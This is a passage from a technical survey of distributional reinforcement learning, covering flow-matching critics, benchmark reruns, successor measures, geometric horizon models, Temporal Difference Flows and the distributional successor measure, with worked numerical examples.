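If the model turns ε into 10 + 3ε, the derivative is 3 and the estimated variance is 9, which is exact. But the formula treats the flow as a straight line, so it fails for the ramp. If the output rises from −28 to 12 over a noise interval of width 0.1, about 1% of draws fall in that interval, where the squared derivative is 400² = 160,000. The squared derivative is roughly 0 elsewhere. The average estimate is therefore about 1,650, but the true variance is 76.

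Value Flows uses the derivative to give each observed step a weight in training:

$$w = \sigma\left(-\frac{T}{|d\varphi/d\varepsilon|}\right) + 0.5$$

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and T is a positive constant that the user chooses. The weight runs from 0.5 for a predictable return to 1 for a very uncertain one, so the critic's training emphasizes cases where the distribution is wide. In tests on two tasks, a good choice of T raised success by 60% on average. For simplicity, Dong and colleagues suggest using a single noise draw per weight, but for the ramp that draw would nearly always produce the lowest weight.

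*FlowCritic* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) weights states in the opposite direction from Value Flows. It divides the standard deviation of the generated returns by the absolute value of their mean, and gives states with a high ratio less influence on the policy. The two choices are compatible because Value Flows weights the training of the critic, while FlowCritic weights the training of the policy, where noisy estimates do harm.

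### Results on 62 tasks

Dong and colleagues mainly tested offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and collects no new experience. The agent gets several candidate actions from a model that imitates the dataset, then takes the one with the highest estimated average return, without using the rest of the return distribution.

They used 37 tasks in which the agent observes the state directly. In 25 of these, from the OGBench benchmark, a robot arm moves cubes, solves button puzzles or operates a drawer and a window. The other 12, from D4RL, involve a robot hand. In another 25 OGBench tasks, the agent sees only images. The baselines were plain imitation, five methods that learn only average returns (IQL, ReBRAC, FBRAC, IFQL and FQL), and three that learn distributions: C51, implicit quantile networks (IQN) and CODAC, a quantile method for offline learning. C51 and CODAC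 were not tested on the image tasks.

Dong and colleagues report that Value Flows achieved success rates 1.3 times higher on average, and the best or nearly the best result in 9 of 11 task groups. The gains were uneven across tasks. Value Flows led by only two or three percentage points in four of the five image groups, and in the fifth it reached 75%, below the best baselines' 87%. On the robot hand it scored 50, below ReBRAC's 59. The largest gain by far was on a 3×3 button puzzle, where Value Flows reached 87% and the runner-up reached 30%.

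That gain has not held up well. Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, reran Value Flows and IQN with the published code and settings. The table shows success rates in percent on the 25 robot-arm tasks:

| Task group | Best average-only method | IQN | Value Flows | IQN, rerun | Value Flows, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
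| Two cubes | 29 | 42 | 69 | 64 | 63 |
| Three cubes | 4 | 6 | 14 | 24 | 20 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 30 | 15 | 87 | 31 | 41 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 25 | 27 | 27 | 29 | 24 |
| Drawer and window | 56 | 40 | 59 | 59 | 57 |
| Average | 29 | 26 | 51 | 41 | 41 |

In the rerun, a quantile method from 2018 does as well as the flow critic. Both still beat the methods that learn only averages when the rerun's results are compared with Dong and colleagues' figures for those methods.

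### Pairing noise with returns by rank

Groom and colleagues also found a flaw in how earlier flow critics were trained. Training pairs noise values with target returns at random, so the same noise value may be matched with a return of 12 in one update and −28 in the next. As a result, the loss stays above zero even when the generated distribution matches the target exactly, and a low loss does not guarantee a small Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The convergence proof for distributional updates relies on that distance.

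Groom and colleagues' critic, FlowIQN, sorts the noise values and the target returns and pairs them by rank. With noise values 0.2 and 0.7 and targets 10 and 1, it always sends 0.2 to 1 and 0.7 to 10. They proved that the squared W₂ distance to the target is then at most the loss times (e²ᴸ − 1)/(2L), where L limits how fast the velocity can change with position. This factor is about 3.2 for L = 1 but about 2,200 for L = 5, so the guarantee is useful only if the velocity changes slowly with position.

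Experiments isolated the effect of sorting by training the same network with and without it. When the return distribution had two peaks, sorting cut the W₂ error from 1.87 to 0.73 when the critic took 2 steps from noise to return, and from 1.50 to 0.65 when it took 32. IQN and C51 were still better, at 0.17 and 0.23. In another task, the right action was the one with the better 90% quantile. The critic trained with sorting always chose it, while the one trained without sorting did so 12% of the time with 2 steps and 57% with 32.

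Sorting has a serious weakness when the next state is random. Each observed step contains only one next state, so the critic sorts the returns from each possible next state separately and ends up averaging their quantiles. The earlier ramp always returns 12 when dry (90% of the time), and 12 or −28 with equal chance when wet. The lower halves average 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−28) = 8, and the upper halves average 12. With γ = 0.9 and 1 point lost on the way to the ramp, FlowIQN would predict 6.2 or 9.8 with equal chance. The average of 8 is correct, but the prediction omits the 5% chance of −26.2. Groom and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted spread is too small in such cases, and note that their offline benchmarks have deterministic dynamics.

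### Do generative critics drift towards a bell curve?

Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*, identify a different problem in critics based on diffusion, a relative of flow matching that removes noise step by step. They argue that these critics eventually predict a bell curve whatever the true distribution is, because each bootstrapped update adds a small fitting error, and the sum of many independent errors approaches a bell curve as γ approaches 1.

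The proof assumes that the errors are independent and average zero, which is doubtful when they all come from the same network. It also describes the accumulated error better than the return. If the return is either 12 or −28, adding a bell-shaped error produces two humps, which merge into one only if the error is large compared with the gap of 40. The direct evidence for the collapse is a toy example.

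Their remedy resembles FlowIQN. The critic takes a quantile level and learns a path, called a diffusion bridge, from that level to the matching return. It trains with the quantile loss, plus a small extra loss that pulls each output towards the return of the same rank among the sorted targets.

Ding and colleagues measured average returns on five simulated walking and running tasks, with three runs each, but did not test the accuracy of the predicted distributions on these tasks. Their critic came first on four tasks. TQC, an older quantile method, won the fifth and came second on the others. Both methods discard their highest return estimates to counter overestimation, which may explain part of their success. Value Flows and IQN scored below SAC on all five tasks, although SAC is a standard agent that learns only average returns.

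### Why would a distribution help an agent that acts on the average?

The puzzle dates from the first Atari results. C51 and QR-DQN chose actions by average return, just as DQN did, yet scored far higher. The table gives their best scores within 200 million frames of training on each of 57 games, as percentages of a human player's score:

| Agent | Median | Mean | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
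| DQN | 79% | 228% | 24 |
| C51 | 178% | 701% | 40 |
| QR-DQN | 211% | 915% | 41 |

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, asked when learning a distribution makes a difference for an agent that chooses actions by their average return. They gave the same experience to two learners, one that estimates averages and one that estimates distributions. If each state and action has its own table entry, the two learners' averages can stay equal throughout learning. Suppose the current average is 10, the target's average is 12 and the learning rate is 0.1. The ordinary learner moves its average to 10.2. The distributional learner mixes 90% of its old distribution with 10% of the target distribution, and the average of the mixture is also 10.2. Both learners then choose the same actions.

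Lyle and colleagues proved this for C51-style bins that cover all possible returns. It also holds when predictions are weighted sums of fixed features, if the learner adjusts cumulative probabilities (the chance that the return is at most z) rather than the probability of each bin. The proofs do not cover quantile methods, whose updates may not preserve the average.

The equivalence no longer holds with neural networks. On two small control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum, a DQN-style learner with fixed features learned faster than the distributional learners. When a network learned its own features, C51 generally did better than DQN, although both reached the same final score on the pole task. So the gain seems to depend on how neural networks learn, and there are three main explanations.

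Learning the distribution of returns gives a network a richer training signal than learning only the average. A network that learns only averages need not distinguish the corridor from the ramp, since both return 10 on average, but a distributional network must. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) says this is why distributional learning improves a network's internal representation of states. This explanation fits the finding that the performance gain appears when networks learn their own features.

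However, Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026), in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, found no such benefit in flow critics. They trained one version of a flow network on single sampled returns, as Value Flows does, and another version of the same network on averaged samples, so that it learned only the expected return. The average-only version succeeded more often on two maze tasks (52% against 30%, and 86% against 74%) and tied on two others. Agrawalla and colleagues instead credit the step-by-step computation, which lets later steps correct earlier errors, and features that stay useful as targets change. When they froze all but the last two layers midway through training, ordinary critics collapsed while flow critics kept improving. This rules out the distribution as the source of the gain in their critic, but C51 has no such steps, so its gain needs another explanation.

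C51 may perform well because its classification loss is more stable than squared error and suits neural networks better. In experiments by Lyle and colleagues, a distributional learner without C51's output function and classification loss did worse than C51, and much worse on the pendulum. They also cite a 2018 result by Imani and White that a distributional loss makes ordinary regression more accurate even with fixed features. If this explanation is right, the benefit comes more from the form of the loss than from the information in the distribution.

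In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) study systems in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. They prove that return distributions in nearby states can still be close in Wasserstein distance if the distribution of next states changes gradually enough with the state. But, as they point out, the average returns are then close too, so the theorem alone does not favour distributional learning. Their argument also rests on experiments, in which distributional losses were smoother and improved the final return on some tasks.

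Learning distributions might improve average performance by lowering the variance of estimates. Bellemare and colleagues suggested in 2017 that it would reduce the effects of a constantly changing policy. Lyle and colleagues rule out lower variance as an explanation wherever their equivalence between distributional and ordinary learners holds, because learners with identical averages at every step also have identical variance. Lower variance could still be the explanation for neural networks, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues measured less variable one-step targets in chaotic systems.

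### High scores from inaccurate distributions

None of these explanations requires the learned distribution to be accurate. Dong and colleagues checked accuracy on one of the drawer-and-window tasks, using 5,000 runs, and reported a W₁ error one third that of C51 or CODAC, whichever was more accurate. But a different agent had collected those runs, so the critics may have been predicting the returns of other policies.

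Groom and colleagues then trained every critic on the same task to predict the returns of a single frozen policy, and compared the predictions with real rollouts from 1,578 state-action pairs. C51 had the smallest typical W₂ error, at 12.2, followed by CODAC (16.4), IQN (16.7) and FlowIQN (18.6). Value Flows had an error of 54.2.

This nearly reverses the order of the scores. In Dong and colleagues' experiments on the five drawer-and-window tasks, C51 succeeded 4% of the time and Value Flows 59%. The comparison is loose because those agents were also learning their policies, but it shows that a higher score is not evidence of an accurate distribution. An agent that chooses actions by their average return only has to rank them correctly to score well. If the robot falls on 1% of ramp crossings, the ramp's average return is 11.6 and the corridor's is 10. An agent whose critic predicts exactly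 11.6 for every crossing will pick the better route each time, even though the critic assigns zero probability to a fall.

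## Predicting which states an action leads to

All the methods so far predict returns under one fixed reward function. The alternative is to predict which states the robot will pass through and apply the rewards afterwards. This approach goes back to the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Dayan wanted two states to have similar descriptions if they lead to similar places.

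For an environment with a limited number of states, the successor representation is a table. The entry M(s, x) is the expected number of future visits to state x when the agent starts in s and follows its policy, with later visits discounted:

$$M(s,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{1}\{S_{k+1}=x\}\;\Big|\;S_0=s\right]$$

The term in curly brackets is 1 if the agent is in x at that step and 0 otherwise. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, start counting at the next state, as here, while Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, also count the starting state.

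### Expected returns for any reward function

Suppose that the reward depends only on the state the agent enters, and call it r(x). The expected return of action a in state s is then

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\sum_x \Pr(S_{k+1}=x)\,r(x)=\sum_x r(x)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\Pr(S_{k+1}=x)$$

The first expression adds up the average reward step by step. The second adds up the same terms state by state, and its inner sum is the expected discounted number of visits to x. The discounts 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying the visits by 1 − γ turns them into shares m(x | s, a) that add up to 1. This gives

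$$Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_x m(x\mid s,a)\,r(x)$$

In words, the expected return is the average reward over the predicted future states, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

Take a robot that is always in one of three places. From the aisle it always drives onto the ramp. From the ramp it gets back to the aisle with probability 0.8 and falls to the floor with probability 0.2, and nobody picks it up. With γ = 0.5, the shares are:

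| Start | Aisle | Ramp | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Ramp | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Floor | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The rows depend on each other through a Bellman equation. In each row, a share of 1 − γ goes to the next state, and the remaining γ is divided in the same proportions as the next state's row. The next state after the aisle is always the ramp, so the ramp's share in the aisle's row is 50% plus half of its 25% share in the ramp's row, or 62.5%.

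Suppose the robot earns 8 points whenever it enters the aisle and loses 8 for every step on the floor. Starting from the aisle, the average reward is 0.25 × 8 − 0.125 × 8 = 1, so the expected return is 2. If the penalty doubles, the average reward is 2 − 2 = 0, so the expected return is also 0. If the penalty stays the same but the robot also loses 1 point for the energy used in each step on the ramp, the expected return is 2 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.75. Scoring a policy on a new reward function like this, without further training, is called zero-shot evaluation.

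An agent can learn the table from single steps. After moving from s to s′, it shifts each entry M(s, x) towards γM(s′, x), or towards γM(s′, x) + 1 if x is s′. As Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, M(s, x) is the expected return from s when the reward is 1 in state x and 0 everywhere else. The rule needs no rewards, so the agent learns these returns for every possible destination x before it has seen any.

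Carvalho and colleagues note that the table describes only one policy and doesn't carry over to new dynamics. If the warehouse puts grit on the ramp and falls become rarer, the shares are out of date. If the penalty doubles, staying off the ramp might become the best choice, but the table only gives scores for a robot that keeps using the ramp.

### From a table to a generative model

A real robot's position and joint angles vary continuously, so it practically never enters exactly the same state twice, and a table of visits to single states would be useless. Blier and colleagues extended the theory to continuous spaces by measuring visits to regions. The successor measure gives each region X of the state space the share

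$$m(X\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\left[\Pr(S_1\in X)+\gamma\Pr(S_2\in X)+\gamma^2\Pr(S_3\in X)+\dots\right]$$

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the states the agent enters after taking action a in state s and then following its policy.

These shares can also be read as probabilities. If the run halts with probability 1 − γ after each step, the successor measure gives the probability that it halts in each state. Such a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This average is called the effective horizon, and it is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

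In *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020) trained a neural network to draw samples from this distribution. In *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition*, Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues (2022) called such networks geometric horizon models, because the halting time follows a geometric distribution. Averaging the reward over the sampled states and multiplying by the effective horizon gives an estimate of the expected return. The samples don't show when the agent would reach each state, but the estimate doesn't require those times because the sampling probabilities already include the discounting.

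### Errors in use and errors in training

The usual way to look far ahead is different. Most world models, which are learned simulators of an environment, predict only the next state. To look 100 steps ahead, a planner feeds the model's output back into it 100 times, so later predictions start from slightly wrong states. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, give a bound on the resulting error for deterministic environments. If each prediction is off by at most ε, and the dynamics multiply the difference between two states by at most L per step, the error after K steps is at most

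$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{K-1})$$

For 100 steps, this is about 10ε when L = 0.9, 100ε when L = 1, and 138,000ε when L = 1.1. Values of L above 1 are normal when a robot handles objects, because a tiny difference in position can determine whether the gripper catches a cube or misses it.

Measured errors grow far less than in the worst case. Li and colleagues tested a one-step model with built-in physics on a simulated cheetah that mostly followed a trained policy. The model's mean squared error was 0.28 after one step, 1.8 after 16 and 11 after 100, and by 200 steps the rollout had become numerically unstable. Their own network predicts the endpoint directly from the starting state and the whole sequence of actions. Its errors were 0.19 after one step, 0.29 after 16, 0.45 after 100 and 1.4 after 200. When the cheetah acted at random, however, the one-step model was more accurate at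 200 steps (0.32 against 0.51). Li and colleagues also note that direct prediction shifts the difficulty to learning, since the effect of 100 actions is harder to learn than the effect of one.

Planning can make model errors more harmful. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner optimising inside a learned model searches for the model's errors, since a plan can look good only because the model is wrong about it. Most methods therefore keep rollouts to between 1 and 20 steps, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). That paper argues for longer rollouts, which reduce the effect of errors in the learned value estimate that agents usually add at the end. After H steps, discounting multiplies any error in this estimate by γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor.

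A geometric horizon model trained for a discount of γ = 0.99 samples from the whole successor measure in one call, without a rollout. Janner and colleagues calculated that a one-step model has to run for 299 steps to cover 95% of that measure. But a geometric horizon model trains on its own predictions, so its errors can accumulate. If each round of training adds an error of at most ε and keeps γ times the previous error, the total can reach ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99.

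One can also compromise by training a model for a shorter horizon and chaining its jumps. A model with a discount of 0.9 jumps 10 steps on average, and 29 such jumps cover 95% of the successor measure for a discount of 0.99. Janner and colleagues conclude that one can shift the build-up of errors between training and use but not eliminate it. Thakoor and colleagues expect an intermediate discount to work best in practice.

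### Temporal Difference Flows

Until 2025, geometric horizon models struggled to predict more than 20 to 50 steps ahead. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Difference Flows*, tried to extend this range with flow matching, the same method that flow critics use for returns. Here the flow turns random noise into a future state. A target for training comes from a single observed step:

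1. Take a step from the data, in which action a led from state s to state s′.
2. With probability 1 − γ, use s′ itself as the target.
3. Otherwise, let a slowly changing copy of the model generate a future state, starting from s′ and the action that the policy would take there. Use this generated state as the target.

Only the third step involves the policy, so a different policy could have collected the data. At γ = 0.99, one target in a hundred is a real observation and the rest come from the model, so small flaws in training can make its predictions much worse at long horizons.

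Farebrother and colleagues compared three losses for training the flow:

- **TD-CFM** treats every target as ordinary data. It draws new noise, connects it to the target with a straight line, and trains the model to predict the velocity along that line.
- **TD-CFM(C)**, the coupled version, reuses the noise from which the copy generated the target and draws the line from there.
- **TD²-CFM** handles real and generated states separately. For real next states it uses ordinary flow matching, with weight 1 − γ. For the rest, with weight γ, it follows the copy's flow from the noise to a random time t and trains the model to match the copy's velocity at the point reached.

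Value Flows also trains its model to match the velocities of a copy, and training on that loss alone could collapse the velocity to zero. TD²-CFM avoids this because the real next states constrain the whole path from noise to state. Farebrother and colleagues proved that all three losses lead to the correct successor measure if every round of training fits its targets perfectly.

In practice the losses differ in how noisy the training signal is. Suppose the copy predicts that the robot will end up at position −1 or 1, with equal chance. For a point that starts at 0, TD-CFM sets a target velocity of −1 half of the time and 1 the other half. The right answer is the average, 0, and the network finds it only by averaging many contradictory targets. With TD²-CFM the target is the copy's velocity at that point, which is already an average. Farebrother and colleagues proved that, when both methods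 start from the same earlier model, the gradient of TD-CFM has a variance larger than that of TD²-CFM by γ² times the variance due to such contradictions. (The gradient is the signal that adjusts the network.)

The coupled version's variance falls in between. Each noise value always leads to the same generated state from a given s′, so targets conflict only where lines cross. If no lines cross, the variance equals that of TD²-CFM. Since the extra variance comes from the model's samples and not from a lack of data, drawing more samples for each update would also reduce it, but would take more computation.

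### How accurate the predictions were

Farebrother and colleagues tested the methods in four physics simulations from the DeepMind Control Suite: a point moving through a maze, a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a quadruped. The training data were 10 million steps collected by an exploring agent, and the models had to predict the future states of a different policy, fixed in advance for each task. The baselines included a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a variational autoencoder (VAE), the kinds of network that Janner and Thakoor had used. The table gives the mean squared error of the expected returns computed from each model's samples at γ = 0.99:

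| Simulation | GAN | VAE | TD-CFM | TD-CFM(C) | TD²-CFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,257 | 1,822 | 356 | 12 | 9 |
| Walker | 3,691 | 2,458 | 225 | 31 | 28 |
| Cheetah | 2,463 | 1,284 | 229 | 141 | 135 |
| Quadruped | 2,635 | 1,156 | 525 | 155 | 142 |

Rewards in this suite lie between 0 and 1, so returns at this discount cannot exceed 100. On the walker, the typical error was about 61 for the GAN, too large for its estimates to be useful, and about 5 for TD²-CFM. On the cheetah, TD²-CFM was still off by about 12. The predicted states improved less than the returns. Outside the maze, their Wasserstein distance from the real future states was only 8% to 14% smaller with TD²-CFM than with TD-CFM. Diffusion versions of the method showed the same pattern but were mostly less accurate than the flows.

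Farebrother and colleagues also tested the explanation based on variance by replacing the straight lines with curves. As the theory predicts, the squared error of TD-CFM(C) rose by 310 on average, while that of TD²-CFM hardly changed.

On one maze task, the error of TD²-CFM stayed roughly constant as the effective horizon increased from 5 to 100 steps, while the error of the other methods grew. At 100 steps, the simplest versions had nearly 10,000 times the error of TD²-CFM. The factor γ² in the theorem rises only from 0.64 to 0.98 over this range, so it cannot explain most of the gap. The likelier cause is that noisy predictions become the targets for later ones.

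Farebrother and colleagues claim accurate predictions at more than five times the horizon of earlier methods. They seem to be comparing their 100 steps with the low end of the earlier range of 20 to 50. Compared with the high end, their horizon is twice as long. But 100 steps is only the average distance, and at γ = 0.99, 37% of the sampled states lie further ahead than that.

Other groups have since adopted the approach. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) uses a variant to learn about future states. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) reports that a model trained this way estimates the successor measure much more reliably than a network that represents the measure only implicitly.

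### Choosing among policies and chaining them

An agent that can predict the future states of many policies can score each policy on a new task and follow the best one. Farebrother and colleagues tried this with a forward-backward representation, a network that approximates the successor measure without generating states and supplies a policy for any reward function. At each step, their agent sampled 128 states for each of 256 policies and scored each policy by the average reward of its states. The agent performed about 30% better than the policy the network supplied for the task. When the agent chose using the network's value estimates instead, performance fell on average, so the gain depended on the quality of the predictions.

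This agent scores each policy as if it would follow that policy forever. But many tasks need a sequence of policies, such as driving to a shelf and then picking up a parcel. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) score whole sequences of policies in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*. Their jumpy world model is a geometric horizon model that takes the policy and the discount as inputs, so one network can jump a short or long way ahead under any of the policies.

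Here is how it scores a sequence of two policies at γ = 0.99, if the robot switches to the second with a probability of about 1% per step. The first policy continues only if the imagined run does not halt and the robot does not switch, so its effective discount is about 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98. The planner samples a state S₁ from the first policy at this discount. Starting from S₁, it then samples a state S₂ from the second policy at 0.99. The run is equally likely to halt before the switch and after it, so both states get a weight of one half:

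$$\hat{Q} = 100\times\left(\tfrac12\,r(S_1)+\tfrac12\,r(S_2)\right)$$

If the model is accurate, this estimate averages out to the true expected return over many samples. Thakoor and colleagues proved this for a single switching probability, and the 2026 paper extends the result to a different probability for each switch.

The planner also uses the model to propose plans. It samples 256 or 1,024 sequences of states that could serve as subgoals, scores the policies that would pursue them, and starts on the best sequence. It can make a new plan as the situation changes. Farebrother and colleagues tested it on the OGBench benchmark, with a simulated ant in mazes and a robot arm moving cubes. HIQL and SHARSA, two methods that learn to pick subgoals during training, served as baselines. The base policy, called HFBC, imitates the dataset. These are the success rates in percent:

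| Task | HIQL | SHARSA | HFBC alone | HFBC with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 91 | 88 | 78 | 92 |
| Giant maze | 65 | 56 | 42 | 79 |
| Two cubes | 6 | 60 | 70 | 77 |
| Three cubes | 3 | 50 | 54 | 83 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 9 | 34 | 67 |

Averaged over five kinds of base policy, chaining policies scored 89% higher on the long tasks than committing to the best single policy, and 201% higher than planning individual actions with a one-step model of the same design. The second comparison is strong evidence for jumping ahead rather than unrolling a model step by step. Results depended heavily on the base policies. With a simpler imitation policy, planning raised success from 0% to 76% on the four-cube task but only from 0% to 3% in the giant maze.

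More accurate predictions do not always produce better plans. An extra loss trained the model to make its long jumps consistent with a short jump followed by a long one. In the giant maze, this cut the Wasserstein distance to the real future states by up to 28%, and fewer predicted paths went through walls. Planning success improved by only about 5%, probably because the planner used jumps of 50 to 100 steps, and the model was already accurate enough at that range to rank the plans.

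Luo and Li (2026), in *Escaping the One-Step Trap*, question whether such planning needs a distribution. They trained 319 models on four tasks, including an ant maze and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. On these nearly deterministic tasks, their version of the jumpy world model solved 48% of episodes with 4,096 model evaluations per decision, while a simpler model that predicts only the expected result of each skill solved 55% with 256. Sampling helped when a skill could end in very different places. In that case, planning with four sampled outcomes instead of one raised another generative model's success rate by 10 percentage points. No model could make up for missing skills, and with random skills all of them failed every episode of Sokoban.

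Luo and Li also found that a model of skills has to predict a skill's duration and end state together. Suppose a skill has an equal chance of reaching a door worth 10 points after 4 steps or wandering for 64 steps and ending somewhere worth nothing. At γ = 0.99, the skill's value is 0.5 × 0.99⁴ × 10 = 4.8. Predicting the average discount (0.74) and the average end value (5) separately, then multiplying them, gives 3.7. Geometric horizon models avoid this mistake because they build the discount into the sampling.

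### Expected returns without risk

Farebrother and colleagues note that the successor measure preserves expected totals but not the statistics of whole trajectories. The derivation loses this information when it regroups visits by state, because each state's sum combines visits from every possible run. A geometric horizon model likewise draws each sample independently, as if from a new run, so its samples don't show which states occur together in one run.

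The spread of rewards among the samples is therefore not the spread of returns. CVaR at 10% depends on the robot's worst runs, so it can't be calculated from the worst tenth of the sampled states, which are only the robot's worst moments. The tests of Temporal Difference Flows could not reveal this problem because the simulations and policies were deterministic, so each start led to only one possible run and the samples differed only in how far along that run they were. On a ramp where one crossing in twenty ends in a fall, estimating the risk for any new reward requires a richer prediction, such as the distributional successor measure.

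## Predicting the distribution over whole futures

Two example worlds each have a start state and two further states, L and R. In world 1, a fair coin toss sends the agent to L or R, where it stays forever. In world 2, a new fair toss picks L or R at every step. The reward is 1 for each step in L and 0 for each step in R or the start state. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the start counts as step 0, so the first reward from L or R has a weight of 0.9.

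The successor measure, which is the expected discounted share of time a policy spends in each state, is the same in both worlds. The start accounts for 1 − γ = 10%. L and R are equally likely at every later step, so they account for 45% each. The expected return is therefore 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 in both worlds.

The returns themselves are very different. In world 1, a run that lands in L returns 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and a run that lands in R returns 0. In world 2, lucky and unlucky tosses mostly cancel out. Each toss has a variance of ¼ and the tosses are independent, so the variance of the return is

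$$\tfrac14\left(0.9^2+0.9^4+0.9^6+\dots\right)=\tfrac14\cdot\frac{0.81}{0.19}\approx 1.07$$

and its standard deviation is about 1.03.

| From the start state | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of time in L | 45% | 45% |
| Average return | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation of the return | 4.5 | 1.03 |
| CVaR at 10% | 0 | about 2.7 |

A geometric horizon model samples future states from the successor measure. From the start state, it samples L and R equally often in both worlds, so telling the worlds apart requires a description of individual runs.

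### How one run divides its time

Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, provide such a description. They take the definition of the successor measure and leave out the averaging over runs. For a run S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on that starts in state s, the share of time in a region X of the state space is

$$\mu(X\mid s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{1}\{S_k\in X\},\qquad S_0=s$$

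This is the run's occupancy, which is random because it depends on how the run turns out. In world 1, the occupancy is 10% start and either 90% L or 90% R, with equal probability. In world 2, the share of L varies from run to run, with an average of 45% and a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

The distributional successor measure is the probability distribution of this occupancy. It is a distribution over distributions, because each possible occupancy is a set of shares that add up to 1. Averaging these occupancies gives the ordinary successor measure. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) derives the same relation for the time a run spends on each state-action pair.

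Wiltzer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a T-shaped maze. The agent walks to the fork, then turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 or goes left with probability 1/3. The distributional successor measure consists of three occupancies with these probabilities. The successor measure averages them into a single occupancy, in which the agent seems to spend a little time everywhere.

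The difference can matter even when there are no rewards. Suppose a security robot should divide its time equally between two halls, L and R. Its policy is perfect in both worlds according to the successor measure. But in world 1 the robot visits only one of the halls in any run, whichever way the coin falls. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises this problem for all objectives that are not weighted sums of the shares of time spent in each state. Such objectives are usually written in terms of the expected shares, as if the agent would run its policy infinitely many times. In practice it runs the policy a limited number of times, and sometimes only once.

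### Return distributions for new rewards

The main theoretical result of Wiltzer and colleagues is that the distributional successor measure converts any deterministic reward function into a return distribution. If r(x) is the reward for being in state x, then

$$Z(s)\overset{D}{=}\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_x \mu(x\mid s)\,r(x)$$

The D again means that both sides have the same distribution. In a continuous state space, the sum becomes the average reward over states sampled from the run's occupancy.

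The proof regroups the return in the same way as the derivation for expected returns, but within a single run. The return is the sum of γᵏr(Sₖ) over the run's steps. Grouping the steps spent in state x gives r(x) multiplied by the run's discounted visits to x, which are μ(x | s)/(1 − γ). The proof never averages over runs, so it preserves the variation between them.

Suppose someone changes the reward for R to −2 per step after training and leaves the reward for L at 1. In world 1, the two occupancies now give returns of 10 × 0.9 × 1 = 9 and 10 × 0.9 × (−2) = −18, which average −4.5. In world 2, the average return is the same, but the standard deviation is only 3.1. Neither calculation needs new data or further learning. The reward function also doesn't have to be a weighted sum of quantities chosen in advance, which is a requirement for methods that track the joint distribution of a few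 cumulants.

The reward does have to be deterministic, meaning that a given state always pays the same amount. Wiltzer and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose that every visit to state A pays a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1, and all other states pay nothing. One run visits A at step 1 and B at steps 2 and 3. Another visits B at step 1 and A at steps 2 and 3. If γ is about 0.618, then γ = γ² + γ³, so both runs have the same discounted number of visits to A and to B. Their occupancies are identical. But the returns have different variances:

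- In the first run, the return is one random payment with weight γ, so its variance is γ² ≈ 0.38.
- In the second run, it is the sum of two independent payments with weights γ² and γ³, so its variance is γ⁴ + γ⁶ ≈ 0.20.

The occupancy doesn't record whether the time in A came from one visit or two, and this affects the spread of the return when rewards are random. The problem disappears if no run can visit the same state twice, as in tasks with a fixed number of steps where the step number is part of the state. One can also include the random event in the state. For example, if a customer's rating is random, the model can predict "delivered, rated 5" and "delivered, rated 1" as separate states, each with a fixed reward.

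### A Bellman equation for occupancies

The occupancy of a run has a recursive structure, just as the return does:

$$\mu(\cdot\mid s)\overset{D}{=}(1-\gamma)\,\delta_s+\gamma\,\mu(\cdot\mid S')$$

Here δ_s stands for a run that spends all its time in s, and S′ is the random next state. So the current state gets a share of 1 − γ, and the rest is divided in the same proportions as in a run that starts from the next state. To assess a particular first action, one draws S′ from the states that can follow that action.

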